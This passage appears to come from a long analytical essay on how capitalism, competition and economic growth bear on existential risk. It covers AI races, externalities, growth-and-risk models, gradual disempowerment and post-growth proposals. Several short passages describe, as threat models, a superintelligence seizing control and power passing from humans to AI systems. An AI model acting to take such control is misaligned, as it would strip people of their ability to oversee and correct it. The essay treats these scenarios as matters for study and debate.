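Some of these examples are weaker than others. Dafoe's claim is only about technologies that give a strong advantage, and changing the weather had doubtful military value, so states gave up little by banning it. Bostrom's conjecture sets no date, so the long delay in using steam does not refute it. But the date matters a great deal for policy, since a fifty-year delay in building a terrible weapon would be well worth having.

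The switch from water to steam is evidence against the idea that the best machine always wins. But it supports the idea that economic competition selects machines, because the steam engine suited employers. It is therefore better evidence for the critics' charge about capitalism than for their case against determinism. Economic competition is half of Dafoe's theory, so he does not overlook it. The critics object that he and others treat it as a force of nature and do not ask whether anyone could change it.

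Many in the field prefer "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why steering many interlinked technologies should be easier than banning a few. Part of the answer may be that a donor can pay for a better vaccine without anyone's permission, while a ban needs the consent of nearly everyone who could break it.

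### How the pursuit of profit can create danger

A company earns money from what it sells, but other people may bear part of the cost, which economists call an externality. The owners of a coal-fired power station, for example, do not pay for the floods that its emissions make worse. Catastrophe is the extreme case, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If its product killed a billion people, nearly all of the loss would fall on others.

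*Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, applies this to an industry that depends on venture capital and rapid growth, where markets reward companies for pushing environmental costs onto others. In a passage quoted in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the sociologist David Garland makes the point about capitalism in general. He credits it with great creative power but calls it "profoundly anti-social" because societies that let private profit and competition govern economic life put themselves at risk.

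Competition can also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. According to *Expert Assessment*, an AI company that delays a launch to study its environmental effects may lose its market position to a rival that does not. But competition often rewards safety too, since few customers want a product that keeps going wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It makes an exception for catastrophes, which are so rare and uncertain that preventing them brings no reliable commercial advantage. The article cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. If this argument is right, markets most discourage caution about catastrophes, the existential risk field's main concern.

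An example with invented figures shows how these pressures work together. Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. If both are fast or both are cautious, they split it equally. If only one is fast, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each fast company adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost both companies $100 billion each and the rest of the world $10 trillion. So each fast company creates an expected loss of $2 billion for itself, $2 billion for its rival and $200 billion for the rest of the world.

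| Choices | Company A ($bn) | Company B ($bn) | Everybody else ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A fast, B cautious | 78 | 18 | −200 |
| A cautious, B fast | 18 | 78 | −200 |
| Both fast | 46 | 46 | −400 |

If B is cautious, A gets $78 billion from speed and $50 billion from caution. If B is fast, A gets $46 billion from speed and $18 billion from caution. Speed is worth $28 billion more in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both companies choose speed. Each ends up $4 billion worse off than if both had been cautious, and everybody else can expect to lose $400 billion, although nobody at either company intended harm. A conscientious chief executive who chose caution while the other company moved fast would lose most of the market and perhaps be fired.

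Both companies would choose caution if choosing speed carried a charge of more than $28 billion. The government would have to collect the money in advance, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because neither company could pay for a $10 trillion disaster afterwards. Both companies should welcome the charge, since each would then make $50 billion instead of $46 billion.

However, both companies would have a reason to fight the charge if the figures were slightly different. Suppose an early launch earned any fast company an extra $5 billion in sales. Each would then make $51 billion if both were fast, compared with $50 billion if both were cautious. A single company that owned both laboratories would also choose speed, because it would expect to make $102 billion instead of $100 billion, while the rest of the world still lost $400 billion. Competition makes the problem worse, but an owner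 who can push losses onto others may take the risk even without a rival.

Companies can use their wealth to stop rules that would cost them money. The best evidence comes from the fossil-fuel industry. Kemp recounts in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that fossil-fuel companies funded scientists and fake community groups to cast doubt on climate science, and that several suppressed their own research. Since the 1980s, Exxon has coordinated industry efforts through a trade association to discredit the science and block international climate policy. Kemp calls this a matter of "public risks and private benefits".

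The evidence about AI companies is thinner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes how a few cloud providers came to control the infrastructure that AI development depends on. That control gives them power, but it is not evidence that they have used that power to weaken regulation.

### Luke Kemp on who creates the risk

Kemp calls the producers of the great human-made dangers the "Agents of Doom". Cremer and Kemp identify them as military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states. In his chapter, Kemp adds that they profit from the danger and obstruct society's response to it. He reports that ten emitters account for over 75% of cumulative emissions, and that the richest 1% of people emit more than twice as much as the poorest half of humanity. In a 2025 Mongabay podcast interview, *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality*,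 he says that two countries hold 85% of the world's nuclear weapons and that only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are developing frontier AI.

Some of these figures are less striking than they sound. Any list of the ten biggest emitters will include China, India, the United States and the European Union, which together hold nearly half the world's people. The three AI companies were ahead in 2025, but Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers were also building large models. Still, the number of decision-makers is small, and Kemp finds this hopeful. It should be easier to restrain a few dozen organisations than to change the habits of eight billion people, although those organisations also have the most money to spend on resisting.

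Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) places this argument in a longer history. According to The Irish Times (2025), it covers 324 case studies over roughly 4,000 years, from Bronze Age empires to the disintegration of Somalia. Kemp calls a society in which a small group dominates everyone else by force a "Goliath". He told Mongabay that the first Goliaths arose where rulers had grain they could see, steal and store, weapons they could monopolise, and land that was hard to escape.

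Inequality later made these societies fragile. Elites fought over a few top positions, ordinary people became poorer, and rulers exhausted the soil or conquered more land than they could hold, until a drought or an invasion made them collapse. Most of these collapses were local or regional. Today's countries belong to one connected economy, which Kemp compares to a hundred ladders tied together, hard to push over but certain to fall together if they fall at all.

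In the interview, Kemp says that wealth inequality grew before each of the big collapses he describes. But in the book he also calls rising inequality "close to an iron law throughout history", a line quoted in Resilience's *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), a review by the sustainability writer Ted Trainer. If inequality nearly always rises, it will have risen before most collapses whether or not it causes them. To show that it causes them, he would need to compare the societies that collapsed with equally unequal ones that survived.

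The book also gives limited support to the view that capitalism is the root of the problem. Goliaths are thousands of years older than capitalism, so Kemp treats domination as the underlying cause and capitalism as one recent form of it. Trainer complains that Kemp "barely uses the word 'capitalism'" and calls his remedies "merely reformist". They include a global minimum wage, a $10 million cap on personal wealth, the break-up of technology monopolies, and a requirement that company boards get approval from juries of randomly chosen citizens.

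Breaking up the big technology companies could reduce their hold over governments, but it could also add competitors to the AI race. Bostrom and two colleagues modelled such a race in 2013 and found that more teams, and more hostility between them, could increase the risk of disaster.

The juries seem more promising, because they would give a say to people who bear the risk but own no shares. Kemp doubts that ordinary citizens on the boards of Shell or BP in the 1980s would have agreed to bury the companies' climate research. He is also sure that a jury would have refused to test the first atomic bomb if its members had known that the physicist Edward Teller worried it might ignite the atmosphere. That is harder to believe of a country at war. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, although they had not been told about Teller's worry.

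### Does the field repress the subject?

Davidson (2022), in *Extinctiopolitics*, explains the field's silence about capitalism as a kind of repression. His title adapts "biopolitics", Michel Foucault's term for government that manages the life and health of populations. "Extinctiopolitics" is the attempt to optimise humanity's future life by predicting and preventing whatever might end it. Davidson borrows Sigmund Freud's idea of a screen memory, a harmless recollection that covers a more disturbing one. He argues that the image of the whole species dying brings to mind disasters already under way, especially the climate crisis, but obscures the social conditions behind them. In his view, the field therefore "both acknowledges and represses" capitalism's tendency to destroy the natural world.

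The field's best-known authors have been relatively unworried about climate change. Ord thinks there is about a one in 1,000 chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe and considers AI a far greater danger. William MacAskill doubts that it could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp objects that both answered an easier question than the one they had set out to answer. Ord asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. Kemp argues that neither paid enough attention to wars and other indirect effects.

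But someone who studies extinction, and believes that many people would survive even severe warming, will give climate change a low probability of causing extinction without repressing anything. Davidson's theory is also hard to test, because under it researchers who ignore the climate are repressing it and those who discuss it are acknowledging it. A better test is whether researchers discuss companies when companies are obviously involved, and with AI they increasingly do.

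### Would another economic system be safer?

The Soviet Union abolished private capital and still created extreme risks. In 1975 it ratified the treaty that bans biological weapons, while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed tainted meat.

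Critics of capitalism can answer that Soviet leaders were competing with capitalist powers, but the Soviet Union and communist China also came close to war with each other in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons. Capitalism is therefore not the only source of extreme risk, and the ambitious claim looks wrong.

The modest claim still holds, because a danger can have more than one cause. The figures in the payoff table would be the same if A and B were government laboratories competing for prestige and budgets. The problem arises when people can impose risks on others who cannot make them stop or pay compensation. Markets often produce this situation, and so did the Soviet state, whose citizens had no independent court or newspaper to turn to. Public ownership alone does not solve the problem. State-owned companies hold more than half of the world's oil and gas reserves.

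Defenders of the field also say it studies the economic causes of risk under other names, such as races, externalities and public goods. A public good, such as protection from a pandemic, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little of it.

For recent work on AI, this defence is largely correct. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has entries for "competitive dynamics" and "power centralization", according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to such risks. *Expert Assessment*, written by environmental experts, cites the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks for the argument that competition puts those who delay at a disadvantage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) notes that political economists and AI safety researchers have both written about the concentration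 of power.

Still, the choice of words affects which solutions people consider. The MIT catalogue describes AI developers or "state-like actors" racing for strategic or economic advantage. It does not explain why a company needs that advantage. The reason usually involves investors who expect a return. Someone who describes the problem as a race will probably propose an agreement to slow down, while a critic of capitalism will ask who owns the laboratories and what their owners expect. The collective bargaining article shows that the two views are compatible, since it recommends an idea from the labour movement as a way to reduce catastrophic risk.

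A more practical objection is that replacing capitalism is not a usable policy. Nobody knows how to do it, least of all in the few years that some researchers think remain before AI becomes very dangerous. The attempt would also be risky, because some of the countries going through a revolution would have nuclear weapons.

This is a good reason not to make abolishing capitalism the field's main project, but it doesn't justify ignoring the subject. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe either, and longtermists still pay people to work on it. By their own arithmetic, if capitalism contributes even moderately to the risk of extinction, it would be worth paying a few people to study the alternatives. There are also many options short of abolition, including strict liability, compulsory insurance, limits on lobbying and public ownership of the most dangerous laboratories.

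Kemp told Mongabay that the obstacle is power, not a shortage of solutions. Trainer, writing for Resilience, asks how anyone could enact Kemp's reforms in a society that Goliaths already control. This is the same objection about practicality, this time from the left. Trainer's alternative does little to prevent catastrophe, since it is to build self-sufficient local communities and hope that the coming collapse is bad enough to end capitalism but not bad enough to end everything.

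### Gradual and accumulating AI risk

Some recent research on AI risk gives the economy a much larger role. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligence seizes control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Ord had written that an existential catastrophe is by nature a single decisive event, so her argument challenges a central assumption of the field. She treats the economy, politics and the military as connected parts of one system. This approach, systems analysis, owes much to Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*.

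Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people change their behaviour. Each of these harms makes the others harder to repair.

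This addresses much of the complaint about lists of hazards, because vulnerability is now at the centre. It also connects extinction with the everyday harms that critics such as Gebru study. But the story does less to explain why companies introduced AI so recklessly. It attributes the economic crisis to "rapid and unmanaged deployment", so the economy appears mostly as something AI damages, and less as a reason people built and released it.

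Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do explain the companies' motives. They first observe that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and farmers and baristas supply it because they want wages too.

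If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, most money would no longer go to workers, and they would lose much of their influence over what companies produce. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to those that did not. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. Even if no AI rebelled and nobody planned it, humans might eventually not have enough resources to feed themselves.

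Competition that puts cautious actors at a disadvantage and corporate power over the state are both central to this account. It also resembles an old socialist argument that workers have power because they can stop working. Kulveit and colleagues note that unions would lose their leverage once companies could replace union members with AI. The criticism that existential risk researchers never look at economic incentives can no longer apply to all of them.

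One weakness of the argument is that an economy can depend entirely on people's labour and still treat them appallingly, as slave societies did. Being needed seems to protect people only if they can also refuse to work. Oil-rich states do give the argument some support, because governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, although political scientists dispute how strong this pattern is.

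Kulveit and colleagues also tend to write about humans as a single group. They acknowledge the common worry that AI will concentrate power in a few people's hands, but they worry more that power will pass to the machines themselves. For years before that happened, though, the owners of AI would gain much of what workers lost. Those owners would have the means and the motive to block reform, as the oil companies did.

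Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds technological determinism even in this newer work. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He counters that people organise and fight back, and that their fear of what AI will do may cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

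He is right that resistance could change the outcome, and calls in 2026 to slow AI suggest that it has begun. But he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation and explain why each might become less effective. They could reply that people need to see the danger before they resist it. In one of their scenarios, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while they lose control of the economy. Technology advances and GDP keeps rising, so the economy appears to be thriving by the usual measures.

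## Does economic growth make catastrophe more or less likely?

Post-growth economists think that pursuing economic growth endangers everyone, and critics of the existential risk field suspect that its researchers are too attached to growth to notice. Some economists close to the field worry instead that slower growth would leave humanity stuck in the most dangerous period of its history.

### The growth imperative

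The growth imperative is the pressure on firms and states to keep expanding output, regardless of what people want. Albert (2024) describes its sources in *Growth hegemony and post-growth futures*. A firm that does not reinvest its profits loses business to rivals that do. Governments need growth to raise tax revenue and to create jobs for workers replaced by machines. Companies and states have borrowed heavily, and growth makes the debts easier to repay. Military rivalry adds to the pressure, because a larger economy can support a larger army.

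Albert doubts that these pressures are irresistible. Japan's output has barely grown since the 1990s and the country is still stable and prosperous, although its government owes about twice what the country produces in a year. Leading states also adopted growth as a political objective only after the Second World War, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union were competing, according to *Dealing with dangerous abundance* (Hasselbalch and Kranke, 2024).

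The critics' best evidence that the field shares this outlook is Bostrom's typology, which counts stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Many post-growth economists would call a society a success if it levelled off with everyone healthy and content.

But Bostrom was writing about technology, which can advance even when the economy stops growing. Stagnation also has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. By that calculation, a century without growth would matter very little. Longtermists who want faster growth therefore need to argue that growth itself makes humanity more likely to survive.

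### The arithmetic of speed

Aschenbrenner made that argument in a 2019 draft, written at Columbia University before he worked at OpenAI. In *Securing posterity*, an essay for general readers in Works in Progress, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He thinks we may be living in a "time of perils", when we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to care sufficiently about safety. If growth stopped now, nuclear missiles would still exist, and every year would bring another chance of war.

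Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every year for 100 years and is safe after that. Its chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If faster progress shortened the dangerous period to 50 years, the chance would rise to about 61%. But if faster progress also doubled the yearly risk to 2%, the chance would be about 36%, roughly the same as without the speedup.

The answer depends mainly on how the yearly risk responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a much fuller version of the argument, use the Greek letter ζ (zeta) for this. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ:

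| Effect of doubling the speed | ζ | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk stays the same | 0 | 1% | 61% |
| Yearly risk rises by about 40% | 0.5 | 1.4% | 49% |
| Yearly risk doubles | 1 | 2% | 36% |
| Yearly risk quadruples | 2 | 4% | 13% |

Since the slow crossing gave a 37% chance, haste helps when ζ is below 1 and hurts when it is above 1.

Nuclear arsenals are close to the case in the top row. They are dangerous for as long as they exist, however fast other technologies develop, so the sooner humanity leaves that condition behind the better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "state risk". "Transition risk" comes from developing something new. If humanity is going to run 100 dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, running two a year instead of one would make a disaster come sooner but not make it more likely, so ζ is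 1. ζ is higher if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, as when companies cut short safety tests to launch first. People who want to slow AI down are often worried about something like this.

The example also assumes that humanity will be safe after the crossing. If the risk stayed at 1% a year forever, the chance of surviving even 500 years would be below 1%, and crossing faster would not help.

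It also assumes that the danger has already begun. In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, one reader pointed out that if the risk is still low and a high peak lies ahead, it might be better to stop. The reader also thought that most people who worry about existential risk want to spend a larger share of resources on safety rather than slow growth. Safety spending can work as well as faster growth. If humanity took the full century but halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, its chance of survival would again be about 61%.

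### Why a richer society might buy more safety

To show why the future might be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who decides for the whole of society. Technology sets the most that people could consume, which they call A. The planner lets people consume a share of this, x, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning productive but risky processes. The yearly risk, or hazard rate, is then:

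δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here k sets the general level of danger, α (alpha) measures how much technology adds to the risk, and β (beta) measures how strongly restraint reduces that risk.

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles what people could consume and they consume it all, the risk doubles. If they consume only as much as before, x halves, x² falls to a quarter, and the risk halves. The risk falls in this case because β is greater than α. Otherwise, society could put every gain into safety and still not reduce the risk.

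Whether society would choose restraint depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, a 1% raise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. When γ is 1.5, it is worth half as much to someone who is four times as rich. The planner weighs the raise against the chance of losing the whole future, so if the raise is worth half as much, the planner will accept only half as much risk to get it.

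The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^−X, where X is the yearly risk added up over all time, so it is above zero only if X is finite. This requires γ to be greater than 1. The value the planner puts on the future then levels off, and the risk she tolerates shrinks fast enough to keep X finite. If γ is exactly 1, the risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years that have passed, and X grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a fixed level, and X again grows without limit. Most estimates of γ are above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

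The risk therefore rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich. They call this the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that economic development first increases pollution and later reduces it. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, today's risk is about 0.1% a year, the risk peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A longtermist would consider this an enormous gain, but an extra risk of about 1% from the leap itself would cancel it.

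Technology in the simulation improves by 2% a year, but on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, because the rest goes to safety. The share that people consume shrinks towards zero, which is a surprising result for a defence of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say plainly that they are not arguing against regulation, and that one benefit of growth is that it brings forward "the day when regulation is severe". They distance themselves from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* some readers take to oppose any such restraint.

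Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism all supported the paper, so the field has paid for an argument in favour of growth. The field has also produced some of the best objections to it. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad thought an early draft contained the best argument for a time of perils. But he objected that the draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology itself raises the risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

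### When every advance is a gamble

The economist Charles Jones models transition risk. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each advance makes people richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone, and his 2024 model of AI has much the same structure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat both as cases in which ζ is 1, so the speed of advances doesn't affect the total risk, and the important decision is when to stop. If γ is above 1, the planner in the roulette model eventually stops, because at some level of wealth another advance is no longer worth the risk.

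An example with invented figures shows how much depends on γ. Suppose people value a year of life at four times what they consume in a year. A new AI system will either kill everyone or make everyone permanently richer, and the alternative is to stay at today's income for ever. This is the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| If it works, people become | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
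| 10 times richer | 37% | 18% |
| 1,000 times richer | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 times richer | 78% | 20% |

If γ is 1, a large enough amount of money justifies almost any risk, but if γ is 2, money can do only so much good, and no amount justifies a risk above 20%. Even 20% is far too high if people can wait until the system is safer.

Jones and the defenders of growth therefore both rely on the idea that rich people care little about becoming richer. If so, rich people will pay for safety, so growth might eventually protect us. But they also have little to gain from the next dangerous invention.

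Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, apply this kind of reasoning to AI that could do every job better than people. Here p(doom) is the probability that such AI causes human extinction. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small probability, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if some risk remained. The promised abundance can outweigh the danger only when they allow the benefits of wealth to grow without limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

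Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stopping completely is the safest course if all the danger comes from new advances. But they argue that if progress will continue anyway, good policy can make faster progress safer. Testing waste water for new viruses protects against every laboratory at once, so running the experiments over fewer years means paying for that protection for less time. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, faster progress would reduce the total risk unless ζ were above 5. Safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself doesn't offer this saving.

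In their more guarded revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth can bring both more consumption and more safety up to that rate, but beyond it people have to trade one for the other, so the result does not support unlimited acceleration.

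The effect of growth also depends on which technologies speed up. In one example in the 2024 paper, safety tools improve on a fixed timetable while more dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. The defence of growth is strongest when growth speeds up the development of vaccines as much as the development of dangerous viruses.

### Who decides how much to spend on safety?

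In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in Australia's Labor government, gave a lecture on the economics of human extinction, the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He argues that the risk depends on the balance between dangerous capability, such as easier pathogen design, and defensive capacity, such as rapid diagnostics. Growth can add to both. Early cities and factories made life more dangerous, but the wealth they created later paid for sewers, hospitals and safer workplaces. Astronomers in rich countries can now watch for asteroids. Nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI are different because the knowledge that makes people richer also gives them new ways to do irreversible harm.

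Leigh expects modern economies to produce too much capability and too little defence. Safety is a public good, so markets supply too little of it and governments can leave other countries to pay for it. People not yet born have the most to gain from safety but have no say. Politicians get little credit for preventing a plague, and nobody has the long record of data that insurers would need to price the risk of extinction.

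He reports Jones's 2025 calculation that, under some assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk would be worthwhile even for people who cared nothing about future generations. In Jones's main "selfish" case, the figure is above 8%. By comparison, the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026 is less than 0.002% of world output. That excludes spending by companies and governments, which would have to be very large to close the gap.

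This is a problem for the defence of growth, because if richer societies buy more safety, today's rich societies should be buying much more than they do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume good policy, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from good. They think slowing technology would reduce total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting. But Leigh's reasons for underspending do not disappear as people get richer. Future generations, for example, still cannot vote.

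The planner is the largest simplification in all of these models. She controls the whole economy, and nobody can overrule her or profit from evading her decisions. In reality, the directors of a few companies and the ministers of a few governments make many of the choices that x stands for. Growth may make the public more willing to pay for safety, but it also gives those companies more money to fight regulation, as the oil industry did.

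Fear of rivals is missing too. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that a country afraid of conquest will spend money on war and dangerous technology no matter how comfortable its people are. A rich country may even want more protection from its enemies, because it has more to lose.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing AI firms instead of a planner. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of human-level AI, but it can raise or lower the danger, depending on circumstances. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor all help in some cases. These findings support the critics' complaint that the organisation of an industry affects how dangerous it is.

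Leigh shares part of that complaint. He says that private incentives push firms towards danger, and he worries that superintelligence could give one company or government overwhelming power. He proposes better testing, safer laboratories, international cooperation and more attention to prevention, but not a change in who owns the laboratories. He does not doubt that progress is good, and he takes the mainstream centre-left economic view that governments should regulate capitalism.

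### The post-growth case

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want the economy to pursue a goal other than GDP growth. The paper argues that the economy, like AI, has an alignment problem. An economy that pursues GDP does not reliably pursue human well-being, so AI developed within it probably won't either.

They describe several ways explosive growth could end badly. Companies competing for profit and market share will rush. If AI makes factories more efficient, people may produce and consume more, which economists call the rebound effect. Humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how far people can safely disturb systems such as the climate. Explosive growth would make that much worse. And if people train a superintelligent system to pursue endless growth, it might treat humans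 as one more resource.

Their alternative is "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any single goal to an extreme. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" gives the idea a shape. Its inner ring marks the minimum that everyone needs, its outer ring marks the planet's limits, and a good economy stays between the two. O'Neill and colleagues also propose a long list of policies:

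- Caps on energy and materials, including limits on the electricity that data centres use or on the computing power available for AI.
- Taxes on environmental damage, wealth taxes, shorter working hours and a job guarantee.
- Non-profit AI laboratories under collective ownership, or a public international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.
- Preference for AI tools that people control over systems that act on their own.
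- Citizens' assemblies and other ways for the public to decide how AI develops.

The fear that AI will absorb the goal of growth is the weakest part of the argument. Developers train today's chatbots mainly to predict text, follow instructions and solve problems, not to raise GDP. Replacing growth with the Doughnut as the goal would not remove the alignment problem either, because a badly designed system could keep everyone fed and the climate stable by greatly reducing the population.

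The argument about competition is much better, but growth may not be the main cause. In a market that has stopped expanding, a company can gain customers only by taking them from rivals, which could intensify the race. The proposals on ownership address competition more directly, but non-profit status alone may not be enough. OpenAI began as a non-profit and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors would give. O'Neill and colleagues could fairly answer that OpenAI was competing in the kind of economy they want to change.

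At first sight, the growth models count against the whole post-growth programme. In these models, if technology stopped improving, the yearly risk would stay above zero and catastrophe would eventually be certain. With the values used in the simulation, even adding the same amount of technology every year would be too slow.

But "growth" here means better technology, whereas most post-growth economists object to rising consumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation, the two can change separately. If people held consumption at today's level while technology kept improving by 2% a year, and put all the gains into safety, the yearly risk would fall by 2% a year, compared with an eventual 0.4% on the planner's path. The chance of long-run survival would rise from 65% to about 95%. The planner rejects this course because she also wants people to be richer and gives less weight to the distant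 future, but a strong longtermist could not reject it for those reasons.

That calculation depends on all the model's simplifications, including the assumption that technology keeps improving however little people consume. Companies might invest much less in research if nobody could buy more of what it produced. Still, the calculation shows that people who want to minimise the risk of extinction have no general reason to favour a consumer boom.

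### Could it happen, and who would lose?

The practical objections to post-growth are more serious. A country that gave up growth alone could fall behind militarily. Albert cites the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who judges that China needs growth of 5% to 6% a year to achieve its aims, including modernising its armed forces. Albert also expects Europe's rearmament after Russia's invasion of Ukraine to strengthen the case for growth there. If only the most peaceful countries stopped growing, their less peaceful rivals would gain a larger share of the world's weapons and computing power.

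Albert accepts that a post-growth world is almost certainly incompatible with a new cold war. He adds that such a war would increase the pressure to grow, so each country's growth gives its rivals another reason to grow.

Voters are another obstacle. Hasselbalch and Kranke concede that people tend not to welcome calls for restraint. Albert cites polls in which most citizens of rich countries put the environment and health care ahead of growth, but people who say this can still vote against a government that makes them poorer. Investors can also move their money abroad. Albert thinks coordinated capital controls could prevent this, but many governments would have to take part.

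Albert imagines a scenario in which energy prices stay high, droughts and floods get worse, and coalitions in Germany, France, Spain and Sweden abandon growth as a goal in the 2030s. Most of Europe, Japan and South Korea follow by 2040, and the United States and China join later that decade. He calls this scenario unlikely. It would also come too late if the most dangerous AI arrives within ten years. Limits on computing power could come sooner, and people who favor growth but fear superintelligence could support them too.

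The most familiar objection is that growth lifts people out of poverty, as it has for hundreds of millions of extremely poor people in China alone. Post-growth economists mostly agree, and O'Neill and colleagues direct their criticism at the pursuit of GDP in wealthy nations. Post-growth economists could also use the growth models to argue for redistribution. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone with a quarter of the income, so redistribution could do a great deal of good without growth, though rich countries have long used it sparingly.

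Rich countries also could not stop growing without affecting everyone else. In Albert's scenario, they buy fewer imports, and poorer countries lose export income and sink further into debt. He solves this by having the United States, the European Union and China agree to cancel or restructure the debts and pay for climate protection abroad. Without such an agreement, people who had consumed very little of the world's output would suffer much of the hardship caused by limiting it.

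## Does talk of "humanity" hide who bears the risk, above all in poorer countries?

Limits on growth would hurt some people far more than others, as would most catastrophes. The existential risk field usually describes its subject as a danger to "humanity". Critics object that this word makes billions of people with very different histories and amounts of power sound like one person with one life to lose. They say it leads researchers to discount peoples that others have already destroyed, and to forget that the people who create a danger are often not the ones who suffer from it.

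### Genocide as a "local" risk

Bostrom classed genocide as a local risk in 2002, noting that it had already destroyed several Native American nations. He wrote that world wars and plagues were tragic for the people they struck, but that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he printed a graph of world population since 1900 and remarked that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust barely show on it.

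In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods call this callous and say it comes close to excusing centuries of suffering because some people survived. They also think genocide fits Bostrom's own definition of existential risk, because people who commit it want to eliminate some ways of being human, which would permanently limit what humanity could become. Schuster and Woods see a colonial attitude here, and find no evidence that Bostrom had read Indigenous responses to genocide.

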